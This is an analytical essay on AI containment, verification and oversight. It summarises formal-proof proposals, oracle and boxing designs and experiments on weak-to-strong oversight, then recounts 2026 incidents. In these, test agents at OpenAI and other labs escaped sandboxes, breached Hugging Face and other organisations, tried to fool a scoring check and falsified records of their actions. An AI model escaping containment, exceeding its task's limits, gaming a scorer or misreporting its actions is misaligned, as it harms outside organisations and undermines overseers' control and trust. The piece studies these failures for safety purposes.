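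In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system certified as safe will remain safe after it next rewrites its own code. He disagrees with Melo and colleagues, arguing that checking one finite machine gives no assurance about the machine it turns into. He also argues that a second AI could not do the checking, because any adequate supervisor would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor.

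Gumbau Mezquita's result, in a single-author preprint, has the same limit as the original proof. Designers could forbid every modification that lacked a proof of safety, though this would also rule out some good ones. The claim about supervisors is less convincing, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A short program that people fully understand can check each line of a proof that only a superintelligence could have found.

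### Proofs about a model of the world

Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, based a safety plan on this difference in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). People would ask a powerful, untrusted AI to write a program and a proof that the program met their requirements. A simple checker would examine the proof, and secure hardware would refuse to run any program whose proof failed. Tegmark and Omohundro also hoped that AI could extract what a neural network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is much easier to prove things about. If a valid proof's assumptions were true, no system could get around it, however clever the system was.

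*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, divides the task of proving an AI safe into three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The proof might only establish a limit on risk, for example that the chance of a forbidden outcome is below one in a million.

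The main objection is that such a proof covers the model, and the world may differ from it. This happens even with computers, which are far simpler than societies. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished proving that the seL4 operating-system kernel, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The proof assumes that the hardware works as described, including that memory keeps its contents. But *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) cites an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some parts of a memory chip so rapidly that it changes data stored nearby. Attackers have done this with ordinary web-page code, and the proof doesn't cover machines on which the attack works.

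Suppose a proof limits the risk to one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The total risk could then be slightly over 1 per cent, and a better proof would hardly reduce it. The 1 per cent may be too low when a superintelligence is choosing among plans, because if it searches for plans that achieve a goal and pass the checker, it may find precisely those that exploit the model's mistakes.

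Dalrymple and colleagues would make the world model cautious and include uncertainty in it, so that the verifier rejects plans whose effects are unclear. This is promising where only a small part of the world matters. Engineers could plausibly prove that a data centre's switch cuts the power when two keys turn, or that a program never sends data to an unlisted address. Proving that a new economic policy or medicine will harm nobody would require a model of how millions of people react, and a specification of harm that nobody knows how to write. Formal guarantees therefore look much more useful for confining an advanced system than for covering everything it might do through people.

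### Confinement and influence

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered what they called an Oracle AI, a system that can affect the world only by answering questions. They found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. According to the related *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, users could fall for traps or manipulation, or become dependent on the answers. The design is still safer than a general AI that can act directly, and its operators can add further precautions.

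A confined system's answers are useful only if they change what someone does. A drug recipe helps patients when a factory makes the drug, and a prediction about a war helps when a government acts on it. But the more people rely on the system, the more it influences the world through them, even if it has no body or internet connection. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought that a system from which no information leaked would be "impossible, or at least pointless".

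Some informal evidence suggests that a confined AI could persuade people to release it through conversation alone. Babcock and colleagues describe role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to let him out, even though they would gain money by refusing. Others repeated the result. These were small games among volunteers, and Yudkowsky did not publish his conversations, so they are weak evidence of how often trained staff would give in. However, a superintelligence might be more persuasive than the humans who played the AI.

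Operators could restrict the system to yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, as Roman Yampolskiy suggested in 2012. One answer leaves little room for persuasion, but the room grows with the number of answers. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry as much information as about 125 characters of text, enough for a short instruction. Babcock and colleagues thought the restriction would be effective against persuasion but would make the system far less useful and much harder to study.

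Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to remove the motive to manipulate people, which they expected most Oracles to have. They proposed an Oracle that picks from a short list of answers and another called a counterfactual Oracle. Suppose people ask the counterfactual Oracle for next month's wheat price. Occasionally, a random draw hides the answer from people, and a program later compares it with the real price and rewards the system for accuracy. If people read the answer, the system gets no reward. It therefore gains nothing by influencing its readers, and its best strategy is to answer as if nobody would read it.

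This works only for questions whose answers an automatic process can score without anyone acting on them. A new drug or a design for a safer AI would be hard to test that way. The argument also assumes that training produces a system that pursues the reward its designers defined, and ensuring this is part of the alignment problem.

Babcock and colleagues studied confinement for a more modest purpose, to let developers test a system before they trust it. They set six requirements for a test container:

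- it blocks unintended inputs and outputs, including radio interference and deleted files left on a disk;
- it keeps logs and debugging data beyond the system's control;
- it has tripwires that shut the system down, which the system can neither remove nor inspect closely;
- it lets developers repeat a test exactly;
- it restores the hardware to a clean state afterwards;
- it prevents separate tests from communicating.

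No available software met all six in 2016, though the authors believed that engineers could build a suitable container by layering existing methods. They illustrated the need for one with an AI trained to get high scores in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game. An AI might use the same bugs to set its score to the maximum of about 2 billion, then break out of the simulated console to record a higher one. It would then be running code on a real server, without any hostile aim, just to raise its score.

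Some researchers call containment "light" if it is about as much trouble as a software library, and "heavy" if it severely slows development or limits what the system can do. Light containment would probably not be enough for an AI that could improve itself, but competing developers are unlikely to accept heavy containment. Testing is also risky, because a system that can find new security flaws could escape during the test meant to reveal that ability. In 2026, AI agents far less capable than a superintelligence escaped their test environments.

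### The first-try argument

Yudkowsky treats this dilemma as the central problem in his warning about the "first critical try", which he and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, restated in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers can safely test a safeguard only on systems too weak to cause an irreversible disaster if it fails, but at some point they have to rely on it with a system strong enough to cause one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot reach once it has left the ground.

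Passing safety tests may be only weak evidence that a system is aligned. Suppose developers think there is an even chance that a system is aligned, and that an aligned system always passes their tests. If a misaligned system would pass only 20 per cent of the time, a pass raises their confidence from 50 to 83 per cent. If the misaligned system can recognise a test and behave well, so that it passes 95 per cent of the time, a pass raises their confidence only to 51 per cent. Better tests would help, but insofar as greater ability makes deception easier, tests are less informative for more capable systems, which are the ones developers most need to test.

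Even if a system is honest, testing can't easily establish that its failures are rare. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) notes that the United States requires aircraft to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours. To be 95 per cent confident that an AI fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, testers would need about 300,000 tasks without a failure, and those tasks would have to resemble the ones the system meets later.

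The usual reply is that capability rises in steps. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, agreed with Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they could still learn useful things from earlier experiments and failures. Weaker models can already deceive people and exploit badly chosen rewards, so researchers can study these faults, test remedies and see which ones keep working as models improve. Each trusted generation can also help people supervise the next, which need not be much more capable.

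This reply works well against the claim that the first try comes without any rehearsal. It is weaker if a system behaves well only while it expects to lose a conflict, because such a system could behave the same way through many small steps and change once it judged that it could win. Small steps would then help mainly by keeping the supervisors close in ability to the system they supervise. Whether that is enough depends on how well a weaker overseer performs against a stronger opponent, which researchers have begun to measure.

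### How weaker overseers perform

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games, each between an overseer and a model trying to defeat oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden killer by discussion and voting. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge picks an answer. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a working program, and another inspects the code. In Wargames, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third decides what happens.

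They measured general ability with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes give each model an Elo score, a rating system from chess. If a model's rating is d points below its rival's, its expected chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^(d/400)).

A model that is 400 points behind should therefore win one comparison in eleven, or 9 per cent. Engels and colleagues also gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent in each game, and fitted lines to show how these ratings rose with general ability. From the lines, they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points more capable:

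| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice the hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent the escape | 9.4% |

Debate's higher success rate is misleading, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. As the gap widens, Debate's rate approaches 50 per cent and the other three fall further. All four rates already reflect the best number of intermediate overseers. In this arrangement, which the paper calls nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises another, until the chain reaches the target system. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

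Nesting, or adding intermediate supervisors, helps only when the game favours the overseer, so it cannot make up for a task in which supervision is hard. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage in a game against an opponent of equal general ability, and ability counts equally for both sides. Against a system 400 points more capable, the overseer alone succeeds 50 per cent of the time. With one intermediate model, each link covers 200 points and holds 76 per cent of the time, so both links hold 58 per cent of the time. If the game favours neither side, the overseer alone succeeds 9 per cent of the time, and adding the intermediate model cuts this to 6 per cent.

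Some of the detailed results are more encouraging than the table. In Debate, judges with more general ability did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from ability than inspectors did because they wrote more faults that worked, but those faults were no harder to notice. In the games played, even the strongest attackers did little better than break even against the weakest inspectors. The 10 per cent figure therefore comes from extending the fitted lines, not from the result of a game.

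Engels and colleagues admit that their games are simple. They instructed the models to behave badly, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might do so differently. Planning an escape in a story is also much easier than carrying one out, and Chatbot Arena partly measures which answers people like. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now well behind the frontier. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but it is more believable that success depends heavily on the task and falls as the capability gap grows. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes earlier experiments with weak judges and strong models in which oversight also broke down when the gap was too large.

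Later work suggests some ways to make supervision easier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which judges were less accurate with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, than with two debaters on opposite sides. Human advisers often misled judges by obscuring the evidence that mattered. Most people who use AI consult one model at a time, which is the less reliable arrangement. But two debaters help only if they really compete, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weaker overseers kept a stronger agent's violations close to a chosen rate of 10 per cent, though the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

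If the first attempt at control succeeds, later ones must succeed too, because developers keep building new systems. Engels and colleagues calculated how long control would last if each new system had the same probability p of escaping it permanently. The chance of still being in control falls to one half after log(1/2)/log(1 − p) systems. At p = 10 per cent, that is between six and seven systems, or 3.3 years if a new one arrives every six months. At 1 per cent, it is about 69 systems, or 34 years. Releasing one system a year instead of two would double these times, unless the slower pace made each step in capability larger and harder to supervise.

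## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

Developers can test containment only on systems weaker than a superintelligence. Several did so unintentionally in 2026, when AI agents left their test environments. In the most serious case, agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI published a technical report about it on 26 August. On the same day, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices.

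### How OpenAI isolated its agents

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking and relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI intended agents on separate tasks to have no contact with each other.

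Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI deliberately made one exception to their isolation and let them use an internal service, shared by many agents, that downloaded software packages from the internet. The isolation therefore depended on this service doing nothing except delivering packages.

### From the first note to the break-in

The trouble began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about the message board in early July.

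On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents' heavy use crashed the service on 4 July. Staff then discovered the intrusion, rebuilt the service and blocked the flaw that had given the agents control. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and had a new message board by that evening.

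On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in public data. The next day, agents used these and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to start running commands on its servers. In under 13 hours, they went from access to one server to administrator control in several parts of the network. By the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, they had run code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories and some internal data.

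Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and said it had reported the incident to law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the test, but by then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Staff connected the two incidents on 20 July, when they found that the agents' files contained credentials Hugging Face had already replaced.

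OpenAI therefore took nine days to recognise its part in the break-in. By then, 55 days had passed since the agents first used the package service to reach the internet. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. These were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined. About 95 per cent of the participants were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well in groups. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6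 Sol, a public model.

The agents divided up the work, and a few assigned tasks to hundreds of others. Some ran experiments that ruined their own chance of passing the test to get information for the group. They also made a lot of mistakes, such as overwriting each other's work and making confident predictions that proved wrong. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began signing their messages cryptographically.

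The agents were trying to pass the test. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the joint report, that within four hours they could cheat on any task by getting the flag without solving it. But agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool this check. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers.

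OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a slightly different account of the motive, calling the search for solutions online a "primary driver". The evidence is consistent with both accounts. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, and it judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully.

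Impossible tasks made cheating much more likely. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of them probably have no solution. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, saying this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), although the group was hacking at the time. Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

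The agents also falsified records of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers examined. All the examples they found were small trials of ways to fool the automatic scorer, and they saw only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. This finding is uncertain because the researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts and gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also chose the period they studied, and the agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

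### Other escapes

The attack led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*, the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular, had left an internet connection open. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, and it treated the real computers as part of the exercise. None of the three organisations noticed the intrusion at the time.

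Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reported that Meta's agents also escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models caused breaches. Neither article gives enough detail to compare these cases with OpenAI's.

The UK's AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. According to Cross, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of those runs, or 8 per cent. Anthropic's three breaches amount to about one in 47,000 runs, but Anthropic counted only break-ins, while AISI also counted milder violations.

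In September, OpenAI confirmed that models it was training or testing had obtained information from the websites of US agencies, among them the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It also disclosed that its models had disrupted an Australian government website earlier in the year. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent entered a data portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme.

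OpenAI's sandbox failed again on 20 September, after the company had strengthened its defences. A model in training reached the internet and sent at least 20 harmless questions to an outside chatbot, including "What is the capital of France". The Straits Times reported that a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand.

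Another case came to light in November. WorkOS, which provides software infrastructure for developers, found that an intruder was taking customer records from an internal sales tool. A security researcher then came forward to say that the intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from a sandbox during a hacking test. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) notes that attackers have used the same agent software, ARTEX, against South Korean banks and other targets. An outsider would struggle to tell an accident with such software from a crime, which is also a problem for the US-China incident channel.

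| Start | Who ran the agents | Assumption that failed | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic, with Irregular | The test network had no internet connection | About three months |
| May | OpenAI | The package service gave agents no way out | 55 days from the first internet access through the service, nine from the break-in |
| 20 September | OpenAI | The strengthened sandbox was closed, and an alert would stop the run | Minutes to notice, over two hours to stop |
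| 25 October | A security researcher | The sandbox would hold a hacking agent | Five days for WorkOS to notice, 12 to learn the cause |

### What caused them

Misconfiguration caused Anthropic's three breaches, and a network check before the tests could have prevented them. A similar check would not have been enough to stop OpenAI's agents in July, because they found flaws in the package service that its manufacturer did not know about.

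Shared suppliers can spread one mistake to several developers. Irregular, for example, has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and developers often use the same benchmarks and security software. This correlated risk makes repairs to shared products valuable. When OpenAI reported the flaws in the package service to the company that makes it, other customers could benefit from the repairs too.

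Slow detection caused much of the damage at OpenAI. The company already had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. Staff also failed to tell the leaders who needed to know about the May sighting, and those who investigated the June alert let the run continue.

The OpenAI agents also exceeded their authority in pursuing their goal, and their reasoning shows that many of them recognised this. The breaches by Anthropic's Claude are much weaker evidence of misalignment, because Claude had been told in its instructions that nothing it could reach was real.

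OpenAI traced part of the problem to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward, which strengthened the behaviour. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model. It found that as training went on, agents probed their surroundings more and serious forms of unauthorised communication increased. A stronger sandbox would contain such a model for longer but would not remove these habits.

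### Ordinary errors or a failure of containment

Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, told ITPro that Anthropic's case showed "a clear design fault", because models can interact with the outside world only if people give them the means. Much of OpenAI's evidence supports a similar view. The company had turned off its usual safeguards and run thousands of agents through one shared service. In its preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

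The attack was also less menacing than its scale suggests. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of it, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face had no warning but shut the agents out by the third day. The obvious remedies are ordinary security measures, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

The pessimistic interpretation is that competent, well-funded teams could not contain systems far below superintelligence. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. OpenAI used the same phrase. The best evidence for this interpretation is that OpenAI's repairs failed. It rebuilt the package service in early July, and agents got out again within two days. It spent much of the summer strengthening its defences, but another model got out in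 September.

The optimists are right that each escape had an ordinary cause. But large computer systems always contain undiscovered errors, and models are getting better at finding them. Fixing the known errors makes another escape unlikely only if developers find the remaining ones before their models do. Developers may manage this, since they can also use AI to search for errors, as OpenAI did in late September. But so far they have mostly learned about the important flaws from the escapes.

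The incidents are less relevant to Yudkowsky's fear of a system that hides its aims until it can win, because these agents wrote openly about what they were doing and were pursuing a test score. OpenAI could also study the failure and respond to it, which supports Christiano's argument that developers learn from weaker systems. But a much more capable system could be dangerous even without a hidden aim if it pursued an assigned task with the same disregard for the task's limits.

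### Better monitoring, and models that are harder to monitor

Besides pausing some of its work, OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment and put two separate layers of network controls around risky work. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. The most important change may be that monitors must now read the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing.

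OpenAI claims that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is a low standard. A monitor with only a 1 per cent chance of detecting each of 700 misbehaving agents would detect at least one of them 99.9 per cent of the time, if the chances were independent, but it would miss an agent acting alone 99 per cent of the time. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence that they would detect unfamiliar kinds.

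Someone also has to stop the run after an alert. In June, staff received an alert and decided to continue. In September, they acknowledged one almost at once, but the run continued for two more hours. A two-hour delay would probably have been short enough in July, when agents needed most of a day to spread through Hugging Face's network, but it may be too long for faster agents.

This kind of monitoring works only while models write down their reasoning in a way others can follow. The July agents did so very openly. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write in their reasoning, so they have less reason to disguise it. However, OpenAI has said that its newest model is harder to monitor. If that trend continues, one of the company's main safeguards will weaken as its models become more capable.

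### Safety cases and automated research

OpenAI has proposed requiring a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before large training runs. Most safety tests come after training, but the 2026 escapes show that a model can do harm before it is finished.

Writing out a safety case would have given OpenAI a good chance of noticing the weakness in its isolation. The protection between the agents and the internet and the protection between the agents themselves both depended on the package service. A single failure could therefore defeat both, so they were not the independent layers that RAND asks for.

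A safety case is limited by what its writers know. If OpenAI had written one in June, the writers might have stated in good faith that agents could not reach the internet, because the people who had seen agents do so had not told them. The writers would also have to predict what a model will be able to do by the end of its training. A developer that judges its own safety case has a reason to be lenient, so the requirement would be much more effective if outsiders reviewed the evidence.

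Anthropic is investigating whether AI can do some of the safety research. In a study it published in August 2026, automated researchers mitigated ten target failures. This is encouraging, because human researchers are scarce and models change quickly. But somebody has to identify a failure before it can become a target, and in the spring nobody in charge at OpenAI had recognised the problem.

AI systems performed less well as researchers in the Hugging Face investigation. Wijk and colleagues could not have covered so much material in six days without AI help, but the systems made errors that a reasonable person would mostly have avoided. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The systems also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. One analysis did not make clear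 that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. People can still catch such errors by checking samples of the work, but this becomes harder as the volume grows.

METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents, including which training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Developers release new models about as quickly, so the findings might arrive after a successor is in use.
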